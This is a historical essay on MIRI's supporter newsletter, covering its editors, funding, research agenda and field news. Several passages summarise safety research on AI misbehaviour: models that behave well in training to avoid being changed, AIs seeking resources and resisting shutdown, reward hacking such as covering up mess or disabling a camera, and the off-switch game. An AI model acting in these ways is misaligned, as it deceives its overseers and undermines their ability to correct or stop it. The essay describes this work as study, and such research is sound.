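# The MIRI Newsletter under Rob Bensinger, 2015 to 2021, as a record of the AI safety field

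## What the newsletter was and how to read an issue

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organizations working on the dangers of very capable AI. Rob Bensinger, a member of its staff, compiled its newsletter for supporters every month from July 2015 through the end of 2021. An issue usually began with news of MIRI's own research, hires and fundraising, followed by a section called "News and links" on papers, organizations and events elsewhere in the field. Together, the issues form a monthly, if partisan, record of AI safety in the years before ChatGPT.

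Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, its official purpose was then to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013 its stated purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The organization sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012 and took its present name in January 2013. That April it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Monthly issues of the newsletter began to appear on the blog before Bensinger's run, starting with the July 2012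 issue.

By mid-2015 the field around MIRI was changing quickly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* the year before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI that produced an open letter. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a grant competition, which MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* called the first of its kind. MIRI was one of the winners. Nate Soares, MIRI's incoming executive director, wrote that discussion of long-term AI risk had "finally hit the mainstream". He credited Bostrom's book, the conference, and the years of movement-building that MIRI's supporters had paid for. One would expect a new director to tell donors the last part, but MIRI did contribute to the conference. It compiled its technical agenda in preparation, and by Soares's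 account the research priorities document that accompanied the open letter cites that agenda extensively.

Puerto Rico falls six months before Bensinger's first issue, so anyone who starts with July 2015 meets the conference only through its consequences.

The handover took two issues. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, had announced on May 6 that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. His last issue, the *June 2015 Newsletter*, is a signed letter to "friends of MIRI" that names Soares as his successor from June 1. A month later, Bensinger opened the *July 2015 Newsletter* with "Hello, all!", introduced himself as MIRI's Outreach Coordinator, and said he would keep readers up to date on MIRI's activities and "on relevant news items". This small change matters somewhat to a historian because Muehlhauser, as head of the organization, could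 speak for its plans, while Bensinger was passing on news, some of it about decisions other people had made.

### Headings, copies and dates

Bensinger inherited a three-part layout from Muehlhauser, whose issues were divided into "Research updates", "News updates" and "Other updates". News from outside MIRI, such as Musk joining FLI's advisory board, mostly appeared under "Other updates". In July 2015 the headings became "Research updates", "General updates" and "News and links". The first section held papers and technical posts, and the second held hires, grants and talks.

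This format lasted about two years unchanged. Most of the issues from May to October 2017 in MIRI's archive still open with "Research updates", but July's leads with a $1.01 million donation and changes to the research priorities. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* starts with hires and grants and lists the rest under "Other updates". The *September 2019 Newsletter* has a single list called "Updates", followed by "News and links". In late 2020 and 2021, the usual heading was "MIRI updates" or, below a lead story, "Other MIRI updates".

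In later issues, lists under headings such as "MIRI updates" often include work that MIRI didn't produce. The September 2019 list includes posts by Daniel Kokotajlo and John Wentworth, which came out of a writing day at MIRI's summer program. The October 2019 "Updates" include a detailed critique by the philosopher Will MacAskill of functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers had proposed. The *September 2021 Newsletter* lists under "Other MIRI updates" an introduction by DeepMind's Rohin Shah to a MIRI result and an essay by Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The heading seems to have meant "about MIRI's concerns", so counting the entries under it would overstate MIRI's output.

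MIRI emailed the newsletter to subscribers and posted it on its blog, and FLI reprinted many issues on its own site. Some also went up on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. These duplicates are useful because some stored copies of the blog posts have lost their bulleted lists. One copy of the July 2015 issue has nothing under "Research updates" or "News and links", but MIRI's archive listing for the same issue shows text after "Research updates", so the list once existed. An empty heading in a stored copy doesn't show that MIRI had nothing to report that month, so it's worth looking for the FLI or LessWrong version.

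The newsletter appears to have had 78 issues from July 2015 to December 2021, one for each month. The archive, as copied on November 4, 2025, lists issues newest first, six to a page. July 2015 is ninetieth on the list, June 2019 is forty-third and December 2020 is twenty-fifth. Counting both ends, that makes 48 issues in the 48 months to June 2019 and 66 in the 66 months to December 2020. A month with two issues could hide a month with none, but this is unlikely because the pages for the second half of 2015, the first half of 2019 and the second half of 2020 each hold exactly their own six months. For 2021, MIRI's blog listings show another twelve issues, one for each month.

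Issues came out less regularly than that sounds. MIRI (2021) posted its February issue on March 2. The *June 2021 Newsletter* went up on July 1 and July's issue on August 3. The September issue and the *October 2021 Newsletter* appeared eight days apart, on September 29 and October 7, and nearly eight weeks passed between November's issue and the *December 2021 Newsletter*, which came out on December 31. That issue led with a bounty MIRI had announced in November, offering up to $1.2 million for a dataset of stories annotated with the thinking behind them. An issue's date is therefore only the latest date by which something had happened, and readers have to follow the link to find the actual date.

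### Bensinger's hand

The MIRI blog lists newsletters under Bensinger's byline, and he occasionally writes as "I" rather than "we". MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* has a correction that begins "Contrary to my previous announcement", about a fundraiser that would not take place. The clearest case is slightly later. Bensinger (2022), in *July 2022 Newsletter*, reported that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for artificial general intelligence from 2057 to 2039. He added in brackets that he put little weight on those forecasts, because many of them were inconsistent with one another, and that he knew of no move toward shorter timelines at MIRI that year. Quoting the 2039 figure without the bracketed comment would misrepresent his scepticism as alarm.

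It is safe to conclude from this that Bensinger wrote most of the wording, but it is less clear who chose the items. He promised "relevant" news in 2015, but a byline can't show whether colleagues suggested links or asked him to leave some out. Statements that use "we" also commit more people than Bensinger. In October 2021, MIRI told readers that "we're quite excited" about the work of Redwood Research, a new alignment organization, and encouraged them to consider applying for jobs there. It seems reasonable to read that as MIRI's view.

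### The February 2016 issue

FLI's reprint of MIRI's February 2016 issue has all its lists, and the issue is short enough to go through whole.

"Research updates" is one line listing three posts from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site MIRI ran for technical discussion. One is about quantilizers, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one, as an ordinary optimizer would. The titles come without explanation, so Bensinger either expected his readers to know the subject already or didn't mind if they skipped the line.

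"General updates" mentions the end of a fundraiser and a $75,000 grant from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The grant was for work on corrigibility (how to build an AI system that doesn't resist correction) with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and a postdoctoral researcher still to be found.

Seven items of "News and links" follow. In the first, the only one about AI capabilities, Bensinger reported that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion 5-0, and he linked a top player's analysis of its play. He also judged the result "a major break from trend in Go progress". He gave no figures for how fast Go programs had been improving, so a historian can use the item as a source for the score but not for the trend.

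Two items record events. New York University had held a symposium on the future of AI, attended by "leading thinkers in AI and existential risk reduction", and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had died. The symposium's date is easy to misread. Bensinger wrote that it took place "this month", which may well mean January, although the issue must have gone out in the first half of February because a later item gives February 14 as a closing date.

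The only entry on outside research is an essay by Paul Christiano on how an AI system could pursue a goal defined in symbols when nothing it can observe stands in for that goal. Bensinger described the topic without saying whether Christiano was right. The only entry on organizations is about a Reddit question session with OpenAI, then a new nonprofit backed by Musk. It includes a bracketed remark that Yudkowsky had joined in. Such remarks help explain why an item was included, since a Reddit question session is minor news on its own, but a MIRI researcher's part in it would interest MIRI's donors.

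The last two items are about careers. Victoria Krakovna argued that people worried about AI safety should consider becoming AI researchers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was taking applications for the Pareto Fellowship, a three-month training program for "ambitious altruists". Reporting is harder to distinguish from endorsement here. The phrase "argues that" attributes the first opinion to Krakovna, but the fellowship item reads like the program's own advertisement, and printing the deadline invites people to apply, even if MIRI never says the program is good.

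Bensinger doesn't recommend anything outright in the February 2016 list. He could be direct when he wanted to recommend something. In the September 2021 issue he called Carlsmith's essay "probably the best existing introduction" to its subject, and in the December 2021 issue he called Wentworth's guide to independent research "excellent". A bare "X writes on Y" means that Bensinger thought readers should know of a piece, not that MIRI agreed with it.

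### The pause and the return

Bensinger did not keep to the monthly schedule in 2022. His July issue covered news going back to the start of April, and the newsletter then stopped until April 2024. It returned with a new lead writer, Harlan Stewart, a former researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, who was to run it "alongside Rob Bensinger". By then MIRI's leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and Stewart told readers that the new top priority was public communication and policy change.

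In the following issue, MIRI (2024) tried to fill the gap by covering the 21 missing months of world news in seven items: ChatGPT, FLI's open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful systems, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, President Biden's executive order, the British AI Safety Summit, the European Union's AI Act, and a list of new capabilities. None of the seven is an alignment paper, so the newsletter is no use as a record of research from those months, when the field's public profile rose fastest.

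A blog copy can change after publication, as this issue's did. Citing a Politico article, the writer had reported that some leading AI companies seemed not to be honoring promises they made at the British summit. A note at the top, dated May 15, 2024, now explains that the writer was no longer sure what the companies had promised or whether they had broken those promises. A copy saved or emailed before that date would not include the note.

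MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* still had the old headings, "MIRI updates" and "News and links". Later issues, such as MIRI's *Newsletter #121*, have numbers instead of month names. The bylines also changed. In Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the MIRI blog, Stewart alone signs #124, of December 2025, while Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger sign #125, of March 2026. By then the newsletter was quarterly and read more like a campaign letter. Number 125 opens with an appeal to buy tickets for a documentary about AI risk, and in it MIRI (2026) reported that the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

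Most outside news went to a separate channel, which MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced in June 2026. The channel offers news and commentary seven days a week, on jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. That issue of the newsletter still closes with "Other updates & links", largely films, marches and political statements. For several of the quarter's main developments, including new AI models and a papal encyclical, Friedman and Bensinger only referred readers to StopWatch.

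## Following MIRI's research, staff and funding through the newsletter

### Research in the open, 2016 to 2018

In the August 2016 issue, MIRI announced that half of its research team would move to a new agenda, described in the paper "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The other half would stay with agent foundations, MIRI's older research into how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI explained that the new agenda started from a guess that general AI might arrive before there was time for much alignment research, and might run on principles not much clearer than those of deep learning at the time.

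The August issue also announced a forthcoming breakthrough in "logical uncertainty", the paper Logical Induction by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, so it cannot help someone put odds on an unproved mathematical statement. Logical Induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It proves that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that the algorithm's probabilities come to reflect patterns among statements well before proofs are found.

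The paper led the October 2016 issue, where MIRI (2016) presented it as an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities "in a way that outpaces deduction". Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that the paper mattered to him because somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He said that no particular algorithm or theorem in it had excited him.

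The same October issue announced a one-year, $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy "to expand our research program". A supporter would naturally take that as approval of the research, because the issue didn't mention Open Philanthropy's criticism of it. In the comments under MIRI's fundraiser post that autumn, a reader named Gregory pointed out that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academics to review MIRI's papers and had come away unimpressed. One comparison, which Gregory himself thought harsh, was to one to three years of work by an unsupervised graduate student. Bensinger agreed that the write-up was "definitely quite critical, and not an endorsement". He conceded that two of the papers contained easy results, one of them with a proof that took less than a week, but argued that the impressive part was how Garrabrant had reached them after noticing a deep flaw in an older theory.

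Gregory bet Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable to MIRI than the last. He lost, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI.

Half the team worked on the machine-learning agenda only briefly. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" because of four new full-time researchers and the departure of Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor. Taylor had led the agenda, which a commenter on the forum called "Jessica's". The July issue did not make clear that a project with half the research staff on it had lost its leader within a year. In its annual fundraiser post that December, MIRI (2017) placed most of what remained of the agenda under one branch of agent foundations. It also disclosed that 2017 spending was about $1.9 million, below the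 $2.1 million to $2.5 million it had predicted, partly because of staff turnover.

The list of arrivals doesn't always show when MIRI first announced a hire. It includes Abram Demski among the four new researchers of July 2017, but MIRI had already told forum readers in autumn 2016 that he had signed on to work full-time.

Yudkowsky and Soares published Functional Decision Theory in 2017. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent should weigh only what its action will cause. Under functional decision theory, the agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that gives the best results wherever that function is computed, including inside someone else's prediction of the agent. Suppose an accurate predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave behind a second box holding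 $1,000. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty, while an agent following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 and gets the million. MIRI linked MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory in the October 2019 issue.

Embedded Agency, which Garrabrant and Demski finished in late 2018, describes problems more than it presents results. Textbook models put an agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski asked what changes when the agent is part of the world, smaller than the whole, and has to reason about itself. They sorted the difficulties into four groups: making decisions without a clear boundary between agent and surroundings, modeling a world too big for the agent to hold in its mind, delegating to other agents it can't fully check, and keeping its own parts from working against each other.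 In its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI called the series the "new core introductory resource" for agent foundations. The exposition was new, but Garrabrant's four headings had already appeared in the December 2017 fundraiser post under slightly different names.

### Nondisclosed by default

That November 2018 issue led with a link to Soares's update, which several staff members had written under his byline. The update described research that MIRI had begun the year before, alongside its work on agent foundations. One aim was to find a new basis for optimization that people could understand and align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used in deep learning. MIRI's programmers were writing much of their code in Haskell. The update gave little more detail because MIRI would now keep most results internal unless someone explicitly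 decided to release them, usually for "a specific anticipated safety upside".

One of his reasons was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from having better ones. He also thought that understanding alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and that it was very hard to tell in advance whether it would. It might turn out like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which can't by itself recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. Researchers who worried about this were flinching away from ideas before they had them. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

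The last of these seems to me the most persuasive on its own terms and the hardest for an outsider to check, because the evidence is researchers' reports about their own thinking.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get useful criticism, help researchers elsewhere and raise money, and he expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, Colm Ó Riain, who ran its fundraising, wrote that some donors had told him they disagreed with the policy, and others that they could no longer judge MIRI against other places to give. An outside review of the year's alignment research had prominently made the same complaints. Donors had trouble judging MIRI's work even before the policy. Gregory had argued in 2016 that if even experts needed long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its work, donors had little basis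 for judging it.

The newsletter continued to list research after the policy began. In December 2017, before the policy, MIRI reported three technical posts, a workshop on Paul Christiano's research and the first two members of a new engineering team. The *January 2019 Newsletter* (2019) has no research items between the fundraiser and "News and links", but by May MIRI had announced a new paper by Vanessa Kosoy, and the April 2020 issue lists two posts by Demski and one by Evan Hubinger. The lists don't describe what the engineers were building. MIRI later called the secret work its largest focus of those years and warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so the 2019 and 2020 lists give the wrong picture of its priorities.

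The most prominent public work of 2019 was Risks from Learned Optimization, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors. Training a model means searching for one that scores well on some objective. Hubinger's group considered the case in which the resulting model is itself an optimizer, which searches for actions that serve its own objective. Good scores in training don't show that the two objectives match, because the model's objective may coincide with the intended one only in training situations, or the model may behave well just to avoid being changed. The June 2019 issue opened with the first two of five posts, and in the July issue MIRI called the finished paper "one of our new core resources on the alignment problem". MIRI (2018) had announced it the previous November as "The Inner Alignment Problem", so a search for the final title may miss the earlier item.

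In 2020 Garrabrant produced Cartesian Frames. A frame consists of a set of choices for an agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that assigns a resulting world to each pair. Many frames can describe the same set of worlds, so the boundary between agent and environment depends on which frame one uses. Garrabrant used frames to define what it means for one agent to be part of another. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) pointed readers to an overview of the framework by Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

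That issue also reported that MIRI had made "less concrete progress than we expected" in its secret research and was scaling it back. In the linked post, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote more bluntly that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Some staff would leave, some would try to rescue the work, and others would look for something new. The newsletter item doesn't mention the departures or use the word "failed".

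The post also raised the possibility of leaving Berkeley. Researchers who had spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside liked the quiet, and MIRI's staff had been considering a move out of the Bay Area for years. In 2021 MIRI narrowed its search to possible campuses near Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York. It then decided to stay, mainly because its strategy was too unsettled to justify a large expense based on guesses about what it would need in two or five years. Bellingham had also come to seem isolated and dark in winter, and Lyme disease is very common in the Peekskill area.

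### Staff and money

MIRI had three researchers in the summer of 2015, when Soares (2015) published five funding targets, from $250,000 for continued growth to $6 million for a second team working on alignment from another angle. The campaign passed $500,000. A winter drive followed, and the January 2016 issue, which FLI published with a donor's appeal as McCaleb and Bensinger (2016), gives the total. The two drives totaled about $983,000. MIRI later reported $960,000 in fundraiser income for 2015, and pledges that arrived late may explain the gap.

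By autumn 2016, MIRI had seven researchers on staff. That year's fundraiser missed its basic target by $160,000, but MIRI then reported raising about $450,000 in an informal push in November and December.

After the $1.01 million donation of 2017 and a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, MIRI expanded its plans and set out to hire about ten more research staff in 2018 and 2019, mostly software engineers. Hiring went more slowly than planned. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three hires, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and lowered the most likely total for the two years to between six and eight. Spending still rose from $1.73 million in 2016 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, which included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

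The newsletter's figures closely match the other records. For the 2018 fundraiser, the January 2019 issue reports just over $950,000 from 348 donors, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives $951,817 from the same number. MIRI's campaign page (2018) lists $946,981 from 345 donors, a small difference that probably comes from gifts still being processed. MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) and the December 2020 issue report grants of $340,000 and $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which add up to the $903,000 in the annual update.

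The 2019 fundraiser fell well short of its $1 million goal. Ó Riain offered eight possible reasons, including the nondisclosure policy, the low price of the cryptocurrency ether and changes in American tax law, but said he didn't know how much each had mattered. He noted that between one and four large donors strongly affected the result every year. Open Philanthropy more than made up for the shortfall. It had already awarded a two-year grant that MIRI announced in April 2019, and a year later MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The April 2020 issue credits part of Open Philanthropy's new grant to Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. According to a note now in the blog copy, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership with Delo and other funders supplied his share.

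MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced the two largest individual gifts in MIRI's history, one from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, and one from "an anonymous long-time supporter". MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) adds that the anonymous donor was the Ethereum investor of July 2017. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the anonymous gift a year through 2024.

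| Date | Source of money | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Fundraiser | $631,957 from 263 donors | Soares, fundraiser post |
| Winter 2015 | Fundraiser | $351,411 from 176 donors | McCaleb and Bensinger, January 2016 issue |
| Autumn 2016 | Fundraiser, $750,000 target | $589,248 from 251 donors | MIRI, fundraiser post |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, one year | $500,000 | MIRI, October 2016 issue |
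| Late 2016 | Year-end push | About $450,000 | MIRI, newsletter |
| 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01 million | MIRI, July 2017 issue |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, three years | $3.75 million | MIRI, December 2017 issue |
| December 2017 | Fundraiser | About $2.5 million | MIRI, 2019 review |
| December 2018 | Fundraiser | Just over $950,000 from 348 donors | MIRI, January 2019 issue |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, two years | $2,112,500 | MIRI, April 2019 post |
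| December 2019 | Fundraiser, $1 million target | $601,120 from over 259 donors | MIRI, 2019 review |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, two years | $7,703,750 | MIRI, April 2020 post |
| 2021 | The same Ethereum investor | $15,592,829 | MIRI, May 2021 post |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | MIRI, May 2021 post |

### Visible thoughts and public arguments

By late 2021 MIRI had money but, by its own account, few plans it believed in. Among the things it tried was a bounty, which led the December 2021 issue. *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* describes a test of whether a language model becomes easier to understand if it learns to write down its thoughts on the way to an answer. The training material would be text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Human authors would write both the story and the reasoning behind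 each step. If a model trained on these produced useful thoughts, people could read them to predict the story or edit them to change it.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, of about 1,000 steps each, and $1 million for a further hundred. Yudkowsky or his delegates would decide what was good enough. Soares wrote that he personally had little hope in alignment plans of this kind but wanted evidence about them. He also hoped to find people who could run projects for MIRI. Staff had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 and found this too slow. By January 19, 2022, the public version had produced one partial story that met the standard. It was 266 steps long, and MIRI paid its author's team $5,320, or $20 a step. In an early 2022 issue of the newsletter, MIRI offered the story as an example for other writers.

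The December issue also listed the first of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of lightly edited chat logs. MIRI (2021) named the participants as Yudkowsky, Shulman, Shah, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center. Soares and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, joined some of the discussions.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to do very difficult things, such as inventing powerful new technology, must be good at searching for plans that bring about an outcome. Getting resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any outcome, so he thought the dangerous behavior comes with the ability and is very hard to train away. Ngo thought an AI might do valuable research, or propose plans for people to carry out, without pursuing large goals of its own. According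 to the page *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* on Issawiki, a personal wiki, he also considered abstractions like "consequentialism" (choosing actions for their results) wrong, or at least messier to apply to real systems than Yudkowsky believed.

Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano was over how abruptly AI will advance. Christiano expected that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, and investors will invest heavily in it. The world would then see several years of fast, visible change before the transformative AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that important abilities can appear once a system passes a threshold. He said that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, though their brains are not so different, and that early versions of a technology often have little effect on the economy. Christiano answered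 the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas companies will be looking for profitable AI all along.

The December issue describes each log in about a line, with no verdict on who argued better. MIRI wasn't a neutral host, and it listed Bensinger among those who added comments to the final log.

### The turn to policy

In 2018 Soares wrote of MIRI's alignment research that "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". By early 2024 MIRI had reversed those priorities. In a strategy update, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, attributed the change partly to the release of ChatGPT, which had made many people, including policymakers, more willing to discuss the danger of human extinction. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new aim as persuading policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development.

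MIRI was again raising money from the public in 2025, and it advertised that fundraiser in a banner across its whole blog. The banner therefore appears at the top of a saved copy of the page for November 26, 2018, the day the 2018 campaign began.

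## Following the field through "News and links", 2015 to 2017

In late 2015, much of "News and links" was about well-known people discussing AI risk. The list in *MIRI November Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) began with Bostrom speaking at the United Nations, Bostrom on the BBC, and Musk and Sam Altman in *Vanity Fair*. In the July 2017 issue, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, five of the six items were technical papers or posts, and three of those came from DeepMind or OpenAI. Two issues can't establish a trend, but the issues between them show where much of the new work came from.

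### New institutions

The December 2015 list opens with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Bensinger reported that Cambridge University was launching the $15 million center with Oxford, Imperial College London and UC Berkeley to study AI's long-term impact (reprinted in Future of Life Institute, 2015). MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a blog post of December 11, adds that the money was for ten years, or $1.5 million a year. MIRI spent slightly more in 2015, $1.65 million, according to *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* (2016), the investment analyst Ben Hoskin's comparison of AI safety organizations for donors.

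The word "launching" was premature. MIRI (2016) reported in March 2016 that the center was still looking for an executive director, and Bensinger did not write that it "has officially launched" until the November 2016 issue (Future of Life Institute, 2016, copy). The first item therefore gives the date of the announcement rather than the launch.

The next item in the December 2015 list was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint venture between FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It was advertising three research jobs, a month after CSER had been looking for four postdocs of its own. These listings are weak evidence that the jobs were soon filled. When Hoskin checked in December 2016, CSER had no published research on its website, though it told him that several pieces were in peer review. He understood that CSER had struggled to hire,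 and he wondered whether a second center in the same city would have the same trouble.

The January 2016 issue covered OpenAI in two sentences, below a magazine feature on AI safety researchers. McCaleb and Bensinger described it as a new $1 billion nonprofit, for which Altman and Musk had "brought together leading AI researchers". The $1 billion had only been pledged.

The clearest development in the links is Open Philanthropy's move, in about a year, from a first review of AI risk to funding a new academic institute. In September 2015 it published an initial review of the risks from advanced AI, which *MIRI News* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) highlighted. By May 2016 it had made AI risk its top focus area for the year (Future of Life Institute, *MIRI May 2016 Newsletter*, 2016). The first item in the September 2016 issue, which the Future of Life Institute (2016) also reprinted, is Open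 Philanthropy's $5.6 million award to Stuart Russell for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

CHAI's principal investigators included Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. A joint internship advertisement on the same blog page as MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the center's aim of reorienting AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". The award was more than three times what MIRI spent in 2016 and about eleven times Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI that autumn, but Bensinger gave it one sentence. MIRI at first abbreviated the center's name as "CHCAI", which is also a useful search term for the early issues.

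In October 2016 MIRI reported, as "a promising development", that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had formed the Partnership on AI to develop best practices for the industry. This seems to have been a stock phrase. The August issue, in the Future of Life Institute (2016) copy, uses "in a promising development" to introduce an item about American regulators who wanted self-driving cars on the road quickly. By February 2017 Apple and OpenAI had joined the partnership, but the item reporting this does not mention best practices.

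### The welcome to OpenAI

The blog post of December 11, 2015 was much more enthusiastic about OpenAI than the newsletter was. Its author called the launch the month's biggest news, was "excited to see OpenAI joining the space", and expected promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research".

In November 2021 the author struck out a sentence and added a note. The note doesn't quote the sentence, but its comments fit only the one about being excited and optimistic. The author now remembered having felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, and having written only from the optimism. The wording could also suggest that the author was hoping for capabilities research as well, when the author meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research but might do a good amount of alignment research too.

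Soares probably wrote the post. A stored copy has no byline, but the writer had been talking with Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman as they assembled their team, and looked forward to collaboration "between our teams". That sounds more like an executive director than an outreach coordinator. The stored copy has also lost the strikethrough on the sentence, so someone who stopped reading before the note would assume the optimism still stood.

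The note is imperfect evidence because it was written from memory six years later. By then OpenAI was a leading developer of the kind of AI that worried MIRI, and hindsight may have exaggerated the remembered doubts. Still, the author had little to gain from admitting to a misleading sentence, and in 2015 had an obvious reason to be polite about people MIRI hoped to work with.

A historian should therefore be careful with MIRI's praise for organizations it wanted as partners. The praise may be sincere but leave out much of what the writer thought. It is more trustworthy when MIRI acted on it or when someone outside MIRI made the same judgment.

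### Concrete problems and off switches

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" passes both of those checks. Bensinger called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in the July 2016 issue, which the Future of Life Institute (2016) reprinted. MIRI had already assigned half its team to similar problems. Hoskin thought the paper was arguably the best of the year.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, Stanford or Berkeley, wrote the paper for ordinary machine-learning researchers. They described five ways in which a system could cause accidents, and used a cleaning robot as their example:

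- **Side effects.** A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase that is in the way, because nothing in its reward mentions the vase.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can cover the mess up, or switch off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that it should throw away a candy wrapper but not a phone.
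- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try new ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that were safe in the office where the robot learned them may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Hoskin's one reservation about papers like this was that new surveys of open problems, unlike new theorems, tend to replace earlier ones rather than add to them.

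The same issue has an item on "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and works out what reward they are pursuing. The method assumes that the person is acting alone and not trying to teach. It also doesn't specify what the machine should do with the reward it infers, since a robot that watches someone fetch coffee shouldn't end up wanting coffee for itself. The paper models the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot therefore benefits from learning those preferences and the human from teaching them, even if the most informative demonstration is a slightly worse way of doing the job.

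Hoskin preferred two papers by Owain Evans and colleagues on the same question, because they did not assume the AI could directly observe how good an outcome was.

The off-switch game, which MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) put first in "News and links", applies this idea to shutdown. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −10 to its owner, and thinks the good case 60% likely. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the action and wait. An owner who knows what she wants will allow the action in the good case and press the switch in the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, then

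E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The robot leaves the switch alone because a press would tell it something.

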